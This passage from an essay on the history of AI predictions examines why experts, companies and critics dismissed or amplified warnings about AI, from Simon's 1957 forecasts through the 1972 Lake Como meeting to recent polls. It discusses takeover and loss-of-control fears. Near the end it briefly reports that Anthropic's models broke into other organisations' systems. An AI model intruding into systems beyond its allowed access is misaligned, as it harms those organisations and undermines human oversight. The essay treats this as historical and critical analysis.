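| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Programs proved a few new theorems by the 1990s, and famous ones in 2026 |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | No computer had done so by 1967 |
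| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about the properties of programs | Most theories never took this form |

Simon admitted that examples of successful programs were "still very few". One had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and another, his own, found proofs in logic. As evidence for the third prediction, he mentioned that a computer at the University of Illinois was composing music, which a competent judge had told him was interesting. Seven years later, Burck reported that one of the more moderate remarks about the resulting suite was that repeated hearings "tend to induce exasperation".

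The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the lecture in a letter, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, to the journal that had printed it. He wrote that anyone who wants honour as a prophet in his own time should follow the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions." In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) understood him to be charging that their predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". A computer chess expert quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* recalled reading about the program behind the chess forecast and laughing "because I knew too much about chess."

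According to American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Marvin Minsky said in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation", and Simon promised that machines would do any work a man can do by 1985. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how the researchers' bold visions became "magnified into excessive claims" as the press relayed them to the public.

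A quarter of a century after the lecture, a writer in The New York Review of Books quoted Simon and Newell's boast as a reason to distrust a new book about machines that would reason and make judgments. In a 1998 email, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

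It was reasonable to stop trusting Simon's dates, but missing them showed only that the tasks were harder than he had thought, and machines might still do them later. His predictions were also promises of progress rather than warnings. Wiener had set no timetable for his missile machine, so Simon's failures gave readers no reason to doubt that a machine could learn to start a war from a badly scored war game. They were a better reason to doubt Good, who warned of danger and also expected the machines too soon.

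### The builders' denials

Many of the people who built the first computers insisted that the machines did not think. *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses* (Jones, 2016) traces this through BBC radio talks. In November 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, announced a British computer that he hoped would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. A month later the mathematician Douglas Hartree objected to the phrase "electronic brain", because the programmer had to work out every possible course of action in advance. He repeated the point in a 1951 series, and Max Newman, the professor of mathematics at Manchester, agreed with him. Turing disagreed in his own broadcast for the series, saying that most scientists probably regarded talk of mechanical brains as "a mere newspaper stunt", but that some did not.

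The newspapers had not invented the comparison between computers and brains. Infostory's *The Undaunted Ambition of American Entrepreneurs and Inventors* (2018) cites historians who found that many pioneers thought of computers as artificial brains. Von Neumann compared the components of an early computer to "the neurons of higher animals" in his report on its design.

Paul Armer, who worked on computers at RAND, admitted in his essay *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines* (written in 1960, reprinted in 1963) that he and other computer builders had rushed to deny that machines think. An engineer who didn't want his colleagues to take him for a showman had a reason to join in, whatever he expected of later machines. Armer's admission deserves some weight because he was criticising his own side.

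Armer sorted the arguments against thinking machines into seven types. One was the "obedient slave", which was still popular enough in 1977 for Creative Computing (1977) to list it as a damaging myth, even more persistent than the belief that computers only do arithmetic. His examples also include the demand that a machine first prove Fermat's last theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy

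xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

if n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat had claimed a proof in the 1630s, but nobody found one until Andrew Wiles did in the 1990s. By this standard, nobody alive in 1960 could think.

Other critics set similar tests. Burck reported that people in computing liked to discuss how to program a machine to write as well as Shakespeare, and concluded that the job might take more talent than Shakespeare had. He also pointed out that even the lowest species can reproduce and live without human instruction, which no computer could do. But almost no human could pass the first test either, and the second has little to do with intelligence, since bacteria can pass it. A machine could fail both and still do the work of an accountant or a general.

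### Pride in being human

Critics may choose such tests partly because they want people to win. In *Computers and the Nature of Man*, Grabiner (1986) compares the computer with the theories of Copernicus and Darwin, which also changed people's view of their place in the universe. She asks whether, if machines can think as we do, we are just thinking machines too. Burck noted in 1964 that many researchers disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it upset people who thought it sacrilegious to imitate the brain.

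Yampolskiy's earlier solo survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth. People may find it hard to feel good about their abilities if a computer will soon surpass them, so some may reject information about the prospect "even if that information is true".

This is plausible, but Baum offers it only as a possibility and doesn't measure how many people it affects. But pride can also lead a researcher who has spent years on a program to exaggerate what it can do. Simon's estimate of machine intelligence flattered his own work far more than Hartree's flattered his.

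### Why the standard keeps changing

People often change the standard for machine intelligence after a machine meets it. In 1957 a chess championship seemed like a serious test. When Deep Blue won forty years later, many people said it had only searched very fast.

Some of these changes are reasonable. People had assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so its victory showed the assumption was wrong, and critics could fairly stop using chess as a test. But critics are being unfair if they treat every success this way, because then no result could count against them. They can avoid this by saying in advance what a success would show.

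Explaining how a machine works also makes its performance less impressive. In two BBC talks in June 1950, the physicist Donald MacKay tried to show that computers were not like minds by describing how they store and handle binary numbers. These operations are dull, but as Jones observes, nobody knew whether an equally detailed account of the brain's basic processes would have made it seem any more capable of thinking.

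In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky wrote that we pay little attention to how we learn and regard learning as something that just happens to us. He suggested that a child who happens to become interested in learning how to learn may improve faster and faster, and that this could lead to great creativity. If he was right, a composer's gift seems mysterious mainly because nobody saw it develop, whereas a programmer can print out the instructions a machine followed.

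Programs have beaten chess champions, proved famous theorems and broken into companies' networks. Someone who says after each success that the task didn't require real thought may be right every time, but changing the standard for thinking does not change what the machines can do.

### What IBM had to sell

The companies that sold computers had a financial interest in reassuring people. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from Taiwan's NCCU, quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck on IBM, which had let Alex Bernstein use its new 704 computer for a chess program, hoping to show businesses that computers could solve difficult problems. Stockholders demanded to know why the company was wasting money on games, and sales executives began to worry that customers would find the machines too threatening to buy. IBM therefore ran what McCorduck calls a "hard-sell campaign", which portrayed the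 computer as "nothing more than a quick moron". Lovelace's remark that a machine does only what we tell it became a sort of slogan.

IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., made the same point more gently. In the mid-1950s Time's *The Brain Builders* reported his plan to mechanise the drab, repetitive thought of everyday business and so free people for creative thought. Infostory's *Man Vs. Machine* (2014) includes his April 1960 statement that computers would never rob man of his initiative and that only human beings can think creatively "in the fullest sense". At about the same time, according to the National Research Council, an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI research. Samuel's reply to Wiener appeared in September 1960.

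The company also surveyed public attitudes toward computers in 1963, and Robert Lee published the results in 1970. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* summarises them as showing that people saw computers as "beneficial tools of mankind" or as "awesome thinking machines". A company that sold tools naturally preferred the first description. The same article reports a later Australian survey in which people worried that computers would take their jobs, dehumanise them and control their lives. The two surveys covered different people in different countries, so comparing them can't show whether the industry's reassurances had lost their effect.

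This is good evidence that IBM wanted customers to think of computers as harmless, but weaker evidence about Samuel's motives. He was still defending his position against Wiener in 1981, long after he had left IBM, so he probably believed it. The company could publicise the experts whose opinions helped sales, without persuading anyone to say anything false. Much of the fear it was trying to calm was about jobs, and the early reassurances about jobs were largely correct.

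### Lake Como, 1972

Researchers had money at stake too. On 11 June 1972, ten men began a five-day meeting at a villa on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie of Edinburgh organised it and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for it. Most of the participants, including John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, worked on AI or in the computer industry. The exception was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

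Michie had selected Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine as background reading, along with a more critical article by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT. On the first and last days, he asked the participants when they expected machines with roughly adult human intelligence, and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over". Their discussions produced a list of dangers:

- people losing control of complex systems because they can't understand them
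- people losing freedom as machines take over decisions
- automatic networks running cities without regard for human values
- computers helping "political megalomaniacs"
- new techniques for watching, persuading and coercing citizens
- "cut-throat" international competition in machine intelligence.

This is a remarkably good list for 1972. The group also suggested a few precautions, such as research on programs that can understand other programs, and state monitoring of access to large databases. But the statement they all signed did not call for action. In it, they agreed that important social consequences could now be seen, but that developing machine intelligence to a significant degree would take more time. McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate".

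Powell calls such claims disingenuous. The record partly supports her, because the people who thought it too early to speculate had just spent several days doing so. Her explanation varies by researcher. McCarthy saw an advantage in waiting for AI because he was speculating too, much more hopefully, that AI itself would help people understand the consequences of different policies.

In Michie's case, Powell emphasises money. The mathematician James Lighthill was then reviewing British AI research for the government, and he recommended moving funds away from "building robots", which was much of what Michie's department did. In April 1971 Michie had described the meeting to the Rockefeller Foundation entirely in terms of threats, including unemployment and military dangers. By the time it took place, its terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad ones, and its title had changed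 from the "social responsibility" of researchers to the "social implications" of their research.

The timing fits Powell's explanation, but she says only that the Lighthill report "might have influenced" Michie's priorities. His later conduct is some evidence against her explanation, because he had more to lose than most of the others yet pressed the subject hardest. He asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study and tried to arrange another meeting in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but couldn't find enough money or interested colleagues. If fear for their grants kept researchers quiet, it seems to have affected Michie less than lack of interest affected the others.

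More direct evidence comes from recent years. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper on deliberately malicious AI appeared, senior researchers contacted its authors, worried that such publications might harm the field's development and funding. Their worries show that some researchers judged a warning partly by the harm it might do to their field, though they don't show that the paper was right.

### Fiction and religion

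Critics could also dismiss the warnings by associating them with something people already distrusted. Asimov called the fear that a creation will turn on its creator the "Frankenstein complex". Burck began his 1964 article with Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice before introducing any computers. In 2009 the main American association of AI researchers convened a panel on the field's long-term future. The panel, quoted by Yampolskiy, said it was sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", a description that leaves out Turing, Wiener and Good. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* asks whether anyone but "a handful of zealots and hysterics" seriously believes that machines imperil the human mind.

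Novelists wrote about travel to the moon long before engineers achieved it, so an idea's appearance in fiction is no evidence that it is false. But if millions of people fear robots because they have seen the same films, their agreement is very little evidence that robots are dangerous.

Lanier, in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), compared belief in AI to a religion whose followers think they are serving a god but are really serving its priests. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, took the comparison further in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015). He described a "Church of Singularitarians" with three dogmas: superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, it could dominate humanity, and the present generation has a duty to prevent this. These are close to the capability, harm and urgency claims. He found in them a struggle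 between good and evil, a coming apocalypse and a hope of salvation.

Warnings about nuclear war also resemble religion. They involve the end of the world, a duty to act before it is too late and a hope of being saved, but the missiles exist. A warning's resemblance to religion therefore doesn't show whether it is true.

Floridi also had better arguments. He repeated a joke from The Economist, which calculated that because the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30, turkeys would be as big as people within 150 years. Growth that looks exponential often levels off, and Floridi was right that computing power might do the same. But machines could far exceed human ability before that happens. He also argued that nobody had any idea how to build a true AI, and that worrying about one distracted rich societies from poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters.

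Floridi offered to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal in an annual contest based on the Turing test before July 2018, but none did. Seven years later, interrogators in a version of Turing's game picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Floridi could reply that this doesn't make the model a true AI, and he had never claimed that computers were harmless. He criticised "AItheists" such as Searle for concluding that there was nothing to worry about, and thought people might harm the whole planet by misusing ordinary technology.

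### When a motive matters

Someone's reasons for making a claim matter when we have to take the claim on trust. Suppose a manufacturer would call its product safe 95 percent of the time if it were safe, and 90 percent of the time if it were dangerous. A customer who first thinks the product is 50 percent likely to be safe should raise that probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent, after hearing the manufacturer's claim. If an independent tester would also approve a safe product 95 percent of the time, but a dangerous one only 20 percent of the time, the tester's approval would instead raise the customer's estimate from 50 to about 83 percent.

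A speaker's motive matters much less when anyone can check the argument. Samuel's reply to Wiener fails because a machine can follow its program exactly without doing what its programmer wanted. His job at IBM has no bearing on whether his reasoning was sound.

Yampolskiy compares the conflict of interest in AI to that of tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. The comparison is a good reason to want independent tests. But medical evidence exposed the tobacco companies, and nobody could have inferred from their profits that smoking causes cancer. In general, explaining why people believe something does not refute it. If a man believes a bridge is safe because he owns shares in it, the bridge may still be safe.

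People who warn about AI have motives too. A frightening prediction can sell books and attract donations, and institutes that study the danger would lose their purpose if it disappeared. Floridi advised readers who wonder whether true AI is possible not to ask people with "abundant financial reasons to reassure you that it is". Pessimists Archive observes that the press treats experts who raise alarms as prophets, while people call critics such as LeCun corporate stooges. Such insults let both sides avoid answering the arguments.

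### Fear as marketing

Most Americans no longer find the dismissals convincing. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" may still think the chance is small. The poll also doesn't show that the danger is real, since most respondents are in no better position to judge it than the office workers of the 1950s were to judge the giant brains.

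Some critics now think AI companies encourage this fear. IBM told customers that its machines were quick morons, but today's laboratories warn that theirs may become dangerously capable, which also implies that the product is powerful. For this reason, Bender and Hanna treat talk of a machine takeover as a form of hype. Their charge is a plausible account of some companies' motives and a good reason not to accept a laboratory's warning on trust.

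The argument that warnings about AI are marketing is weaker when outsiders can check what a laboratory reports. The break-ins that Anthropic reported affected other organisations' systems, and an outside evaluator is investigating them. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the models broke in whether or not the announcement helped to sell them. Fear does not seem to work very well as marketing to the public, since all five surveys that Our World in Data compares found more Americans negative than positive about AI. It may work better on investors and governments, who have more reason to pay for a powerful machine even if it frightens them.
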